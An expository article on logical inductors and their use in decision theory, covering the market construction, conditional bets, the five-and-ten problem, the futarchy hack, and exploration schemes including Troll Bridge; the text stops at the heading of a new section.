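# Logical inductors in decision theory: traders, prices and agents that share beliefs

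## How a logical inductor works: traders, wealth and prices

A logical inductor is a procedure that assigns probabilities to statements of logic and mathematics and revises them day by day as it computes. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) introduced the concept in *Logical Induction* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as market prices, and they count the reasoner as rational if no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited amounts against those prices while risking only a limited amount. The *Logical Induction* topic page on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the later discussion, similarly defines high-quality beliefs as those that are computationally difficult to win bets against.

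Logical inductors are useful in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among actions, because an agent that runs on a computer is a mathematical object, as is a program that tries to predict what the agent will do. Each program's output follows from its code and input, but the agent usually has to act before it could compute either output. With sensible probabilities for those outputs, it could still compare its options. How well this works depends on where the probabilities come from, particularly which bets shaped them.

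### Uncertainty about what follows from what one knows

Someone who knows which program a computer runs can still be unsure of its output for two reasons. The program may take an input that the person has not seen, such as the result of a coin toss. This uncertainty is empirical, and observation removes it. Or the person may know the input but not have done the calculation, for example if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Garrabrant and colleagues call this uncertainty logical, and thinking alone can remove it.

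Standard probability theory covers only empirical uncertainty. Its axioms require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. But in classical logic, every statement implies any true statement. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, and a consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. No reasoner with finite computing time can do this in general.

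The best-known argument for the axioms has the same problem. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to the person who accepts them but together guarantee that person a loss. Frank Ramsey, in an essay published in 1931 after his death, and Bruno de Finetti, in a work of 1937, argued that rational probabilities do not allow a Dutch book, and they derived the axioms from this condition. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book just by knowing a logical fact that the reasoner does not.

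Garrabrant and colleagues keep the test but limit the bookmaker to betting strategies that a program can produce in polynomial time, meaning that the program's running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Polynomial time is a convenient choice. A stricter limit would give a cruder but faster reasoner, and a looser limit would do the opposite.

### The market, the traders and the criterion

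A market, in the sense of the 2016 paper, is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day n = 1, 2, 3, .... The list for day n gives every sentence φ of a formal language a rational price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1. A share in φ pays one dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so a price of 0.75 represents a probability of 75 percent. The prices for one day make up the reasoner's belief state on that day. In the inductor that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, only finitely many sentences have a nonzero price on any given day, so the whole belief state can be written down.

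The deductive process settles bets. It is a list of finite sets of sentences D_1, D_2, D_3 and so on, each containing the one before. In the paper's standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The definition allows other sentences too, so in a decision problem the sets can include sentences that state which action the agent took and what it received.

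A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in D_n true and respects the connectives "and", "or" and "not". A world in which some enormous number is both prime and divisible by four therefore stays plausible until the deductive process lists sentences that exclude it by the connectives alone. The requirement is deliberately weak because a program can check the connectives for finitely many sentences, whereas checking for every hidden contradiction would require the logical omniscience that the theory is meant to avoid.

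A trader is a program that takes the day n as input and returns a trading strategy. For finitely many sentences, the strategy fixes how many shares to buy as a function of all prices up to and including that day's. In symbols it has the form

T_n = ξ_1·(φ_1 − P_n(φ_1)) + … + ξ_k·(φ_k − P_n(φ_k)),

where each ξ is a number of shares and each bracket stands for one share bought at the day's price. A negative ξ means a sale. Traders build the functions ξ from past and present prices, rational numbers, addition, multiplication, the maximum of two numbers, and a form of division that cannot divide by zero.

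One of the paper's example strategies uses the fact that φ and "not not φ" are either both true or both false. The trader buys P_n(not not φ) − P_n(φ) shares of φ and sells the same number of shares of "not not φ". Suppose φ costs 0.50 and "not not φ" costs 0.60. The trader then buys a tenth of a share of φ for 5 cents, sells a tenth of a share of "not not φ" for 6 cents, and keeps the one-cent difference whether φ is true or false.

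In a given world, a trader's holdings are worth its cash plus one dollar for every share it owns in a sentence true in that world, minus one dollar for every such share it has sold. The trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, taken over all days n and all worlds plausible on day n, has a lower limit but no upper limit.

A trader can exploit a market that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day. If the trader buys one share a day, it could lose 50 cents per share until day t, when the proof appears in the deductive process. From day t on, it gains 50 cents every day, forever, and its possible loss never exceeds t/2 dollars.

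Under the definition, a trader can also profit from shares that never pay out individually. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable, but neither φ nor ψ is. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents spends 5 dollars. Once the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the holdings are worth at least 10 dollars in each. If the market kept offering those prices, the trader could repeat the purchase without limit, even though no proof would ever settle φ or ψ.

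A market is a logical inductor relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to that process. Such traders can still make money under this criterion, but they can't make unlimited money on limited risk. Because the criterion rules out only unlimited gains, a market can satisfy it, but it implies little about the market on any particular day.

### Why orders must be continuous in the prices

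Prices depend on what the traders are about to do, and what the traders do depends on the prices. Without some restriction on the traders, this circular dependence has no solution. For example, a sentence χ might be true exactly if its own price is below 50 cents. Traders want to buy χ at any price below 50 cents, because it is then true and worth a dollar, and to sell it at 50 cents or above, because it is then false and worth nothing. If a trader switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there is no price at which supply and demand match.

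Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require the number of shares in every order to be a continuous function of the prices. A small change in price then makes only a small change in the order, and if a trader buys at one price and sells at another, there is a price in between at which it does neither. In effect, traders have only finite-precision access to the prices. They can still approximate a rule that jumps at a threshold by using an order that is zero up to the threshold, rises in a straight line over a narrow band, and stays constant beyond it.

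Continuity also determines how an inductor handles paradoxical sentences. In one example, the nth sentence in a sequence states that its own market price on day n is below 0.8. This price converges to 0.8 as n grows. It comes so close that no efficient trader can determine which side of 0.8 it is on, and any efficient check finds it below 0.8 about 80 percent of the time. A more predictable pattern would give a trader a profitable bet.

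### From a list of traders to a list of prices

*Logical Induction* (2016) proves that for every deductive process there is a computable logical inductor. The proof is a construction with three subroutines, named Budgeter, TradingFirm and MarketMaker.

The construction starts from a numbered list of every efficiently computable trader. Many of these traders are reckless, and there is no general way to tell from a trader's code whether its losses will stay bounded. Budgeter therefore gives each trader a fixed stake, say one dollar. Before a new order goes through, Budgeter computes what the trader's existing holdings are worth in each plausible world and, if necessary, shrinks the order so that the total loss does not exceed the stake in any of those worlds. This calculation is finite because only finitely many sentences are involved on any day. Budgeter leaves a trader's orders unchanged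 if the trader would never have overdrawn its stake. If a trader's losses stay below a thousand dollars, dividing all its orders by a thousand keeps its losses below one dollar, and if its gains were unlimited, they remain so.

On day n, TradingFirm then takes the first n traders on the list, multiplies the first trader's orders by 1/2, the second's by 1/4, the third's by 1/8 and so on, and places the sum as a single order. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … equals 1, the firm can never lose more than one dollar. If the trader in position k would make unlimited gains against the market, the firm receives 1/2^k of those gains, which is still unlimited, and the other traders together can lose at most a dollar of it. So if any efficient trader exploits the market, the firm does too, and the problem reduces to making a market that the firm can't exploit.

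MarketMaker defeats the firm by setting the day's prices in anticipation of its order. If the firm traded only one sentence, MarketMaker could just look for the price at which the firm switches from buying to selling. With many sentences, the order for one can depend on the price of another, so the argument needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that a continuous function from a cube into itself maps at least one point to itself. The cube here is the set of all possible price lists for the sentences the firm trades. The function takes a price list, raises each price by the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices or lowers it by the number the firm would sell, then replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1.

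At a fixed point of this function, for each sentence, either the firm places no net order, or the price is 1 and the firm is buying, or the price is 0 and the firm is selling. A share pays between $0 and $1, so the firm cannot profit by buying one for $1 or selling one for $0. The day's trades therefore cannot bring the firm a gain in any world.

The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches through rational price lists until it finds one close enough that the firm's gain on day n is at most 1/2^n. The firm's gains over all days therefore total at most one dollar. This means the firm does not exploit the market, and so no efficient trader does. MarketMaker outputs the price list as the belief state for day n, and one more trader joins the firm the next day. A trader's orders may depend on the prices but not on the other traders' orders that day. A later proposal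 lifts this restriction by letting traders see each other's trades.

### Wealth, and the order of the list

A market with two traders shows how the prices learn. It simplifies the algorithm, and its numbers are a calculation made for this illustration. Trader A has a wealth of 1 and holds that sentences of a certain kind are true 90 percent of the time. At a price p it demands 1 × (0.9 − p) shares. Trader B has a wealth of 2, puts the figure at 30 percent, and demands 2 × (0.3 − p) shares. The market clears when the two demands add up to zero:

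(0.9 − p) + 2 × (0.3 − p) = 0, which gives p = 0.50.

At that price A buys 0.4 shares from B for 0.20. If the sentence proves true, the shares pay 0.40, so A gains 0.20 from B, leaving A with 1.2 and B with 1.8. When a similar sentence comes up, the market clears at (1.2 × 0.9 + 1.8 × 0.3) / 3 = 0.54. If the first sentence proves false instead, A has 0.8, B has 2.2, and the next price is 0.46.

The price is an average of the traders' opinions weighted by their wealth, and wealth moves to the traders who predict better. Three true sentences in a row raise the price from 0.50 to 0.54, 0.58 and then 0.62. This resembles Bayesian updating, with hypotheses in place of traders and their probabilities in place of wealth. The price moves more slowly than a Bayesian's probability would, because these two traders risk only a small part of their wealth on each bet. A Bayesian who began with weights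 of 1/3 and 2/3 on the same two opinions would move from 0.50 to 0.66 after one true sentence.

In the full algorithm, traders need not hold definite opinions, many of them trade in combinations of sentences, and bets can stay open for a very long time. A trader's wealth is what it can still afford to lose, which is its weighted stake plus its gains so far. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter presentation of the same work, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede that how their inductor updates its beliefs is not very transparent. The toy market is a guide only to the direction in which prices move.

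The toy market shows how much starting wealth matters, and in the algorithm starting wealth depends entirely on a trader's place in the list. If A had started with 2 and B with 1, the first price would have been 0.70 instead of 0.50, with the same two opinions and the same evidence. Position matters far more in a long list, where the trader in twentieth place starts with 1/524,288 of the first trader's wealth. If its wealth grew by 20 percent with every bet, as A's did, it would need 73 successful bets to catch up with the first trader, assuming the first trader's wealth didn't change.

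The proof works for any ordering of the traders. Two inductors built from different orderings both satisfy the criterion, and they can disagree for as long as it takes the better traders to accumulate wealth. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if someone changes its prices in any way on finitely many days, for example by setting every price on day 23 to zero. Two inductors agree in the end on sentences that the deductive process eventually settles, but they may differ permanently on sentences that it never settles. The average of two logical inductors need not be a logical inductor.

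This is a substantial limitation for decision theory. The beliefs an agent gets from a logical inductor depend on the order of the inductor's list, and the logical induction criterion doesn't determine which order is correct.

### Bets that are off if the action does not happen

To choose between actions, an agent needs conditional probabilities for what each would lead to. Traders can bet on these using ordinary shares. Let A be the sentence "the agent takes this action" and let U be the sentence "the agent gets the good outcome". A trader who buys one share of "A and U" and sells p shares of A holds a conditional contract, which is a bet on U at price p that is cancelled if A is false.

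If A is false, neither kind of share pays anything. If A is true, the trader owes p dollars on the shares of A and receives one dollar if U is true as well, which is exactly what someone would have who had bought a share of U for p. The package costs P(A and U) − p × P(A) at the outset. It is free when

p = P(A and U) / P(A),

and this ratio is the usual definition of the probability of U given A.

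Suppose A costs 0.20 and "A and U" costs 0.12, so the conditional price is 0.60. The trader pays 0.12 for one share of "A and U" and receives 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12 for selling 0.6 shares of A. If the agent takes the action, the trader gains 0.40 when the outcome is good and loses 0.60 when it is bad. If the agent does something else, the trader neither gains nor loses. A trader therefore loses no money on a false prediction about an action as long as the agent never takes that action, and a trader with enough wealth can use such a prediction to block a good action.

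Early in a market, the ratio that gives a conditional probability can exceed 1. The paper gives the example of a belief state that prices "φ and ψ" at 0.12 and ψ alone at 0.01 because no trader has yet corrected the inconsistency, which would make the conditional probability 12. The paper therefore caps the ratio at 1. It also proves that conditioning all the prices of a logical inductor on a sentence ψ produces another logical inductor, over the original theory with ψ added as an axiom. It is less clear how useful this theorem is for choosing actions. When the deductive process refutes ψ, as it does if ψ states that the agent takes an action it provably does not take, the price of ψ tends to zero and the added axiom contradicts the rest of the theory.

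Most decision problems have more than two outcomes, so the agent needs an expected value. For any quantity X between 0 and 1, Garrabrant and colleagues divide that range into k steps and define the expected value as the average price of the k sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/k", and so on up to "X > (k−1)/k". For example, if k is 4 and the prices are 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, the expected value is 0.6. Using conditional prices instead gives the expected value of X given an action.

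### What the criterion guarantees

"Logical Induction" derives a long series of theorems from the criterion. The common method is to suppose that the prices lack some desirable property, describe a trader who would profit from this without limit, and conclude that a logical inductor must have the property. Because the proofs use only the criterion, the theorems hold for every logical inductor, not just the one that the algorithm produces.

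The simplest result is that the price of each sentence converges to a limit. If it did not, there would be some level p and some margin ε such that the price fell below p − ε infinitely often and rose above p + ε infinitely often. A trader could keep buying at the low price and selling at the high one forever, gaining at least 2ε each time. By similar arguments, the limiting prices form a consistent probability distribution. The limit is 1 for every theorem, 0 for every refutable sentence, and strictly between 0 and 1 for every sentence that the theory leaves open.

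A procedure that waited for proofs could match most of this, so the results on timing matter more. If a program can write down a sequence of theorems in polynomial time, the inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, even if the deductive process doesn't prove that theorem until much later. For example, suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input. The inductor's day-n price for the sentence "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" tends to 1, without the inductor running the program. Where there is no efficiently computable pattern, prices tend towards frequencies. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" on day n tends to 10 percent.

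Calibration means that among sentences priced near 80 percent, about 80 percent are true. For a logical inductor, this holds on any efficiently computable sequence of decidable sentences where the price is near 80 percent infinitely often, provided that the proportion of true sentences among those priced near 80 percent converges. Such proportions do not always converge, and "Logical Induction" gives the example of a sequence in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences, where all the sentences in a block share one unpredictable truth value. The right price for each is 50 percent, but after a block of a billion true sentences, nearly every sentence the reasoner priced at 50 percent has turned out true.

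The average error tends to zero even without this condition if a polynomial-time program can determine the outcome of each earlier case before the next prediction is due.

An agent that chooses by its own prices needs accurate beliefs about those prices. The introspection theorem shows that a logical inductor has approximately accurate beliefs about its current prices. Let φ_n be an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, and let a_n and b_n be bounds that can depend continuously on the market's prices. If the price of φ_n on day n lies between the bounds by at least a small margin, then the price that day of the sentence "the price of φ_n lies between a_n and b_n" is close to 1. If the price of φ_n lies outside the bounds by at least the margin, the price of that sentence is close to 0. Both the margin and the error shrink to zero as n grows. The theorem gives no guarantee when the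 price of φ_n is within the margin of a bound.

Other theorems concern future prices. The expected value of a quantity today tends to equal today's expectation of what its expected value will be on a given later day. So an inductor does not keep pricing a sentence low while expecting to price it high next week. A stronger result, called self-trust, is roughly that the probability of φ, given that the later price of φ will be above p, is at least p.

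"Roughly" matters when a sentence refers to its own price. Let φ be the sentence "the price of φ on that later day will be below 0.5". Given that the later price is exactly 0.5, φ is false, so the inductor assigns it a very low probability. Given only that the later price is extremely close to 0.5, the inductor assigns φ a probability of about 0.5. An inductor thus generally defers to its later prices, but not where a paradox makes them wrong.

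These guarantees all concern what happens as n grows without limit, and the bounds on how soon they take hold are poor. The theorem about day 23 shows that no stronger reading is possible, because any property shared by all logical inductors must hold even if the prices are nonsense for any finite number of days. The framework's strength is that calibration, self-knowledge and the other properties follow from just two requirements, computability and resistance to exploitation by efficient traders.

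The algorithm is computable, in that it finishes each day's work in finite time, but it is far too slow to run. Every day it must simulate one more trader, value the accumulated holdings in every plausible combination of truth values, and search for suitable prices for all the traded sentences at once. Just 50 logically unrelated sentences have more than a quadrillion combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues present the algorithm as a theoretical account, not a practical tool, and add that it does not choose which sentences to work on. It therefore cannot direct its computing time to the sentence that an agent's next decision depends on.

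### Evidential and causal expected utility

The prices give an agent probabilities, but the agent still needs a rule for choosing an action based on them. Two rules dominate the literature, and they differ in how they treat facts that are correlated with an action but not caused by it.

The evidential expected utility of an action is the average utility the agent expects given that it takes the action. It equals the sum, over all possible utilities u, of u times the probability of u conditional on the action. Taking the action counts as evidence about everything correlated with it, including a prediction someone made beforehand.

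The causal expected utility of an action is the average utility it would produce across the states of the world that it cannot influence, weighted by the probability of each state. The agent uses the same probabilities whichever action it is considering, so a correlation between the action and an earlier prediction does not affect this average.

Conditional contracts directly give the agent the quantity that evidential decision theory uses. To calculate the quantity that causal decision theory uses, the agent must also know which facts it cannot influence, and the price of a sentence does not contain that information.

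## Choosing actions from market prices

The simplest agent built on a logical inductor uses the day's conditional prices to calculate the evidential expected utility of each action, then takes the action with the highest value. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Scott Garrabrant (2017) applied this rule to a choice that should be easy and argued that the agent can get it wrong forever.

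### The five-and-ten problem

On each day n the agent takes either 5 dollars or 10 dollars. Write A_n for the amount it takes. Its utility U_n is A_n/10, so the 5 is worth 0.5 and the 10 is worth 1. The agent's program is

A_n = 5 if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10), and A_n = 10 otherwise,

where E_n stands for the expected value at the prices of day n.

Ideally the agent would settle on the 10 with any logical inductor, but Garrabrant describes one with which it settles on the 5. It resembles the inductor in the 2016 paper, except that one trader, which later posts call an enforcer, starts with most of the wealth. Every day the enforcer spends all its wealth on conditional contracts that hold the value of taking the 5 near 0.5 and the value of taking the 10 near 0. The agent takes the 5 because its value is higher. The deductive process then lists the agent's action and the utility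 it received. The enforcer loses nothing on its contracts on the 5, because its value for the 5 was correct. Its contracts on the 10 lapse because the agent did not take the 10, and the enforcer gets its stake back. With its wealth intact, it makes the same trades the next day.

A toy market like the one in the previous section shows why better-informed traders cannot stop this. The numbers were calculated for this illustration. The enforcer has a wealth of 99 and bets that taking the 10 never brings a utility of 1. A second trader has a wealth of 1 and bets, correctly, that it always does. The conditional price settles at the wealth-weighted average, 0.01, so the agent takes the 5. The second trader would need as much wealth as the enforcer to raise the price to 0.5 and get the agent to take the 10, but it earns nothing while the agent keeps taking the 5.

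Garrabrant assumes that the deductive process reports A_n and U_n by the following day. If the reports arrive later, the enforcer can do the same on a sparser sequence of days.

None of this violates the logical induction criterion. The prices of "A_n = 10" and "A_n = 10 and U_n = 1" both tend to 0, as they should. But the agent decides by their ratio, which can be almost anything. The guarantees that Garrabrant and colleagues proved constrain the two prices, but they do not constrain their ratio when both tend to 0.

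The general difficulty is the untaken-action problem. A false prediction about an action can keep the agent from ever taking it, and then no observation tests the prediction. The problem does not depend on money. In Garrabrant's talk *What Would I Do?* (2020), an agent always wins when it goes left and wins half the time when it goes right. An inductor can price winning at about one half given that the agent goes right and about zero given that it goes left, and then the agent goes right forever. Whether this happens depends on the inductor, so nobody can prove that the agent will learn to go left.

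Agents that reason by proof have a similar fault. Such an agent might prove "if I take the 10, I get nothing" and so take the 5. The statement is then true, because an "if" statement with a false condition is true in classical logic. Garrabrant regards these spurious counterfactuals as the same phenomenon.

### The futarchy hack

The economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, a form of government in which prediction markets make the decisions. *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw* (2025) gives the example of Tesla's board wondering whether to fire Elon Musk. The board opens two markets on what Tesla's share price will be in six months. Bets in the first market lapse unless the board fires Musk, and bets in the second lapse unless he stays. If the price is higher in the first market, perhaps the board should fire him.

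An investor with enough money could get the board to keep Musk by betting that the share price will collapse if he goes. Because he stays, the market refunds the bets, and the investor can use the same money to block the next decision. Garrabrant described this weakness in a comment under *Futarchy Fix* (2017), a post by Abram Demski, and traced the failure in the five-and-ten problem to it. Garrabrant called it the futarchy exploit, and Demski (2023) calls it the futarchy hack in *FixDT*.

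Garrabrant left open whether the hack matters in practice. In a human market, outsiders can bring in new money to bet the other way, which an inductor's traders cannot do. But outsiders have little reason to do so, since a bet on an option the board rejects ties up their money and pays nothing.

A commenter on *Futarchy Fix* suggests settling such bets with models. Anyone who predicts disaster would have to supply a short program that fits the data so far, and an opponent could answer with a rival program that shows no danger. This might settle a bet on a policy that nobody tries, but the commenter did not intend it for the logical questions that an inductor faces.

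Another reply would have investors put their money on policies instead of on predictions about them. The system picks each policy with a probability proportional to the money behind it. It then takes money from the chosen policy's backers, according to how far the result falls short of the best possible one, and gives it to the backers of the other policies. Under these rules, nobody can block a policy for free. The commenter concedes that investing becomes quite risky even for someone who knows exactly what will happen. Payment also depends on results in Caspar Oesterheld's theory of bounded inductive rationality, which *FixDT* ranks among the best remedies.

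### When a proof arrives in time

The five-and-ten problem may be too easy to make its intended point, because a one-line proof shows that taking the 10 gives a utility of 1. In the discussion under Garrabrant's post, Sam Eisenstat pointed out that an inductor will handle this instance if its prices always respect the logical connectives and it prices every proved sentence at 1. The sentence "if A_n = 10, then U_n = 1" then has a price of 1, so "A_n = 10 and U_n = 1" must have the same price as "A_n = 10". As long as that price is above zero, the conditional price of "U_n = 1" given "A_n = 10" is 1, and an enforcer cannot change it, however wealthy it is.

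Eisenstat treats the example only as an illustration. Logical inductors are meant for decisions where the agent lacks the computing power to prove what each action yields and must generalise from earlier cases. Suppose the payoff depends on a program that takes a year to run, and the agent must choose today. The payoff can't be proved in time, and consistency does not determine the ratio, so the enforcer regains control. Eisenstat thought this kind of problem would require new ideas.

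Alex Appel (2018), in *Passing Troll Bridge*, found that even the standard algorithm gives the enforcer less power than Garrabrant's argument needs. Budgeter, the subroutine that limits each trader's losses, shrinks an order only if it could lose too much in some plausible world. Once a proof shows that taking the 10 brings 10 dollars, this is true in every plausible world, so a trader that buys the matching shares risks nothing and Budgeter doesn't limit its order. A trader with very little wealth can wait for the proof, order the largest number of shares it can specify, and overwhelm the enforcer. Appel concludes that the "proof" that different inductors may settle on different amounts is invalid, but still strongly suspects that the right ordering of proofs could make any given inductor settle on either amount.

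Appel's modified algorithm closes this loophole by tying the number of shares a trader can move in a day to what it can afford to lose. The resulting market is not strictly a logical inductor, because a trader whose bets on settled sentences grow fast enough can exploit it. According to Appel, every theorem in the 2016 paper still holds for it, which suggests that the logical induction criterion is somewhat stronger than those theorems require. Enforcers keep their power in this market, and also in the standard one whenever the deductive process does not prove in time what the untaken action would yield. Those are the cases Eisenstat considered important.

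Another commenter asked whether one very rich trader is representative of the difficulty. The commenter proposed funding extra traders at each decision to bet on every action, so that the market would always give each action a probability of at least ε and the enforcer would lose its wealth. Eisenstat answered that the enforcer would lose nothing, because its contracts on the 10 would still lapse, whatever probability the market had given that action. The agent must therefore sometimes actually take the 10. Researchers often study worst cases like the rich trader because the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse. Eisenstat expected the problems they find this way to correspond to real ones in superintelligent agents, but he was less sure of this and called the question difficult.

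### Trader order as preference

A 2026 proposal argues that the agent is not making a mistake. The criterion does not fix the order of the traders, and an early trader can keep the agent taking the 5 forever. The proposal treats this order as a preference built into the inductor. On this view, the agent strongly prefers the 5, so a utility function that ranks the 10 higher does not fit its behaviour. Getting an agent that takes the 10 would then mean ordering the traders differently.

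An observer who only wants to predict the agent can say that it prefers the 5, since this forecasts every choice correctly. But this description fits the agent's program badly. The program compares expected values of U_n, and it picks the 5 only because the market values the 10 at about 0 when its true value is 1. An agent that preferred the smaller sum would take it without any such false belief about U_n. If something made the market-based agent take the 10 on several days, the enforcer would lose money when its contracts came due, the price of the 10 would rise, and the agent would switch to the 10. An agent that really preferred the 5 would still choose it after learning that the 10 pays more.

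One worry about the proposal is that it recognises only preferences revealed in behaviour. Its answer is that if a revealed preference caused prediction errors inside the inductor, some wealthy trader would be pushing towards the 10 and might eventually win. This safeguard fails in the five-and-ten problem, because the trader that is right about the 10 earns nothing as long as the agent takes the 5.

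In *FixDT*, Demski suggested more tentatively that the futarchy hack might be a failure to aggregate preferences, in which a trader's attempt to rule out an outcome is a vote against it. On this view, the preference belongs to the trader. The agent still loses half a unit of utility every day by its own utility function.

### Exploration with a fixed probability

To make the enforcer's bets on the 10 count, the agent has to take the 10 now and then. Exploration means taking each action on a small share of occasions whatever its expected utility. Garrabrant's modified agent uses a small threshold ε, such as 0.01, and follows the first of these rules that applies:

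1. If P_n(A_n = 5) < ε, take the 5.
2. If P_n(A_n = 10) < ε, take the 10.
3. If E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10), take the 5.
4. Otherwise, take the 10.

If the market prices "A_n = 10" below 0.01, the agent takes the 10 and each share pays a dollar. Traders could make unlimited money if this kept happening, so they bid the price up to about 0.01, where no efficient trader can tell whether it will fall above or below the threshold. The agent ends up taking the 10 about one day in a hundred, in a pattern that looks random to the traders, without randomizing. The self-referential sentence with a threshold of 0.8 in the previous section works the same way.

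The enforcer loses money on each of these days. In the toy market, the first exploration raises the second trader's wealth from 1 dollar to 1.98, and the next raises it to 3.88. After seven explorations, the second trader has 52.6 of the 100 dollars, the conditional price passes 0.5, and the agent starts taking the 10 by choice. With ε at 0.01, seven explorations take about 700 days.

From then on the agent takes the 5 only when it explores. Garrabrant's exact claim is that the lower density of days on which it takes the 5 is at most ε, which means that the running share of such days keeps returning to ε or very close to it, though it may be higher in between. In the discussion of *What Would I Do?*, he explains that such a program might make the same choice many times in a row and still be unpredictable to the market.

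With ε at 0.01, taking the 5 on one day in a hundred reduces average utility from 1 to 0.995, a small loss compared with getting 0.5 forever. When a listener at the talk called the exploration rule awful, Garrabrant agreed but thought it was the best method available at the time.

### Exploration that falls to zero

With a fixed ε the agent never gets closer to optimal behaviour. Alex Mennen (2017), writing up an idea of Garrabrant's in *Density Zero Exploration*, looked for an exploration rate that falls to zero and still bankrupts every enforcer. A rate of 1/2^n on day n falls too fast. The expected number of explorations is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and a rich enough enforcer survives a finite number of losses. A rate of 1/n also fails, even though the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, because an enforcer can bet only on days that are powers of 2, where the rates 1/2, 1/4, 1/8,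 … again add up to 1.

A reply in the discussion of *What Would I Do?* describes three traders who can prevent exploration on a sparse set of days. One holds the value of going left at 0. Another keeps the price of "the agent goes left" just above 1/n, so the exploration rule never applies. A third keeps the value of going right slightly above 0. Traders lose money each time they inflate the price of a false sentence, but these days are sparse enough that the total loss is limited.

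Mennen's solution is to explore enough on every set of days that a trader could single out. Choose a computable probability distribution p that gives some weight to every efficiently computable set X of days. On day n, explore with probability

For day n, the sum is Σ_X p(X) · X_n, where X_n = 1/k if n is the kth day in X, and X_n = 0 otherwise.

On any infinite set X, the exploration rates are at least p(X), p(X)/2, p(X)/3 and so on, so their sum is infinite. The overall rate still tends to zero. For example, if the set of powers of 2 has a weight of 0.01, the agent explores on day 2^20 with a probability of at least 0.0005, whereas the 1/n rule would give a probability of less than one in a million.

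Since exploration depends on the prices, it remains to prove that the agent explores infinitely often. The obvious proof assumes that it doesn't and introduces a trader who sells shares in the sentence "the agent explores today". On day n a share sells for about 1/n, and nearly all the shares turn out worthless, so the trader's income grows without limit, which the criterion forbids. *A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* (Appel, 2018) points out that this argument can fail if the trader has to wait a long time to learn whether the agent explored. Until then, every share it has sold might cost it a dollar. If it sells faster than the reports arrive, its possible losses have no limit, but if it waits for each report before selling again, it may sell too seldom for its income to grow without limit. Suppose the report for day n arrives on day 2^n. A trader that starts on day 2 can then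 sell on days 4, 16, 65,536 and so on, and its total income of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … never reaches 82 cents.

Appel later added a note that the difficulty "isn't really an issue" if there is an easily computable sequence of days on which the report for each day arrives by about the next day in the sequence. In the illustration, days 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on form such a sequence. Mennen's construction explores on its kth day with a probability of at least p(X)/k, so a patient seller would earn an unlimited amount on that sequence if exploration ever stopped.

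### Traps and poor estimates

Exploring less often does not help if a single trial can do permanent damage. Mennen notes that an agent must never take an action that destroys all value forever, but exploration requires it to take every action infinitely often. Appel's *Musings on Exploration* (2018) lists actions an agent should not try, including launching a nuclear arsenal and flying downward when close to the ground. If an agent explores independently with probability ε = 0.01 at each decision, it has a 95 percent chance of exploring at least once in 300 decisions.

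A commenter objected that the agent learns mostly from explorations by similar but simpler agents, so any particular agent would run little risk. Appel replied that the standard formulation still involves infinitely many explorations over all time.

Exploration also produces poor estimates, because a conditional price is a ratio and a small denominator magnifies errors. If the price of "A and U" is off by 0.001, the conditional price is off by 0.002 when the action's probability is 0.5, and by 0.1 when it is 0.01.

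Appel would prefer an agent that experiments only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by experimenting, and does not expect a trap. The usual setting for logical inductors cannot represent this reasoning because it scores each day separately. AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent, plans ahead in this way, but it can also get stuck. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed that if AIXI initially assigns a high probability to a world that punishes any departure from one course of action, it will never depart from that course. This is very similar to what an enforcer does to the five-and-ten agent.

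### Explored actions and chosen actions

Garrabrant considers a different defect more serious. An agent that explores can take an action either because it has the highest expected utility or because the exploration rule applies, and the action's consequences may depend on the reason. At the very least, the program's running time may differ. Other agents may also find the action easier to predict in one case than in the other.

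In the Troll Bridge problem, the agent can stay put for a utility of 0.5 or cross a bridge for a utility of 1. A troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, if and only if the agent crosses because of its exploration rule. Suppose the market starts by valuing crossing at less than 0.5. The agent then crosses only to explore, and the troll blows up the bridge every time. The price of a successful crossing falls towards zero, which is accurate for the crossings that take place but badly wrong for crossing by choice. Exploration can never correct this error, because the agent isn't crossing by choice when it explores.

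In *Musings on Exploration*, Appel calls this an unfair test because most learning methods experiment in some recognisable way, and a troll could target any of them. *Passing Troll Bridge* also describes an enforcer that helps the agent. In Appel's modified market, this enforcer buys contracts on a successful crossing whenever they cost less than 51 cents, so the agent keeps choosing to cross. The argument assumes unbiased feedback and relies on an unproved conjecture that traders who bet against a successful crossing will almost never become as rich as the enforcer.

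The same gap between explored and chosen actions also occurs without a troll. *Predictable Exploration* (2017) points out that exploration only shows an agent what happens when it takes an action unpredictably. An agent whose payoff depends on what others predict it will do needs to know what happens when it takes the action predictably. In a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate the agent, exploration therefore teaches the agent to defect, because the opponent cannot foresee the exploratory defections.

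## When the predictor uses the agent's own beliefs

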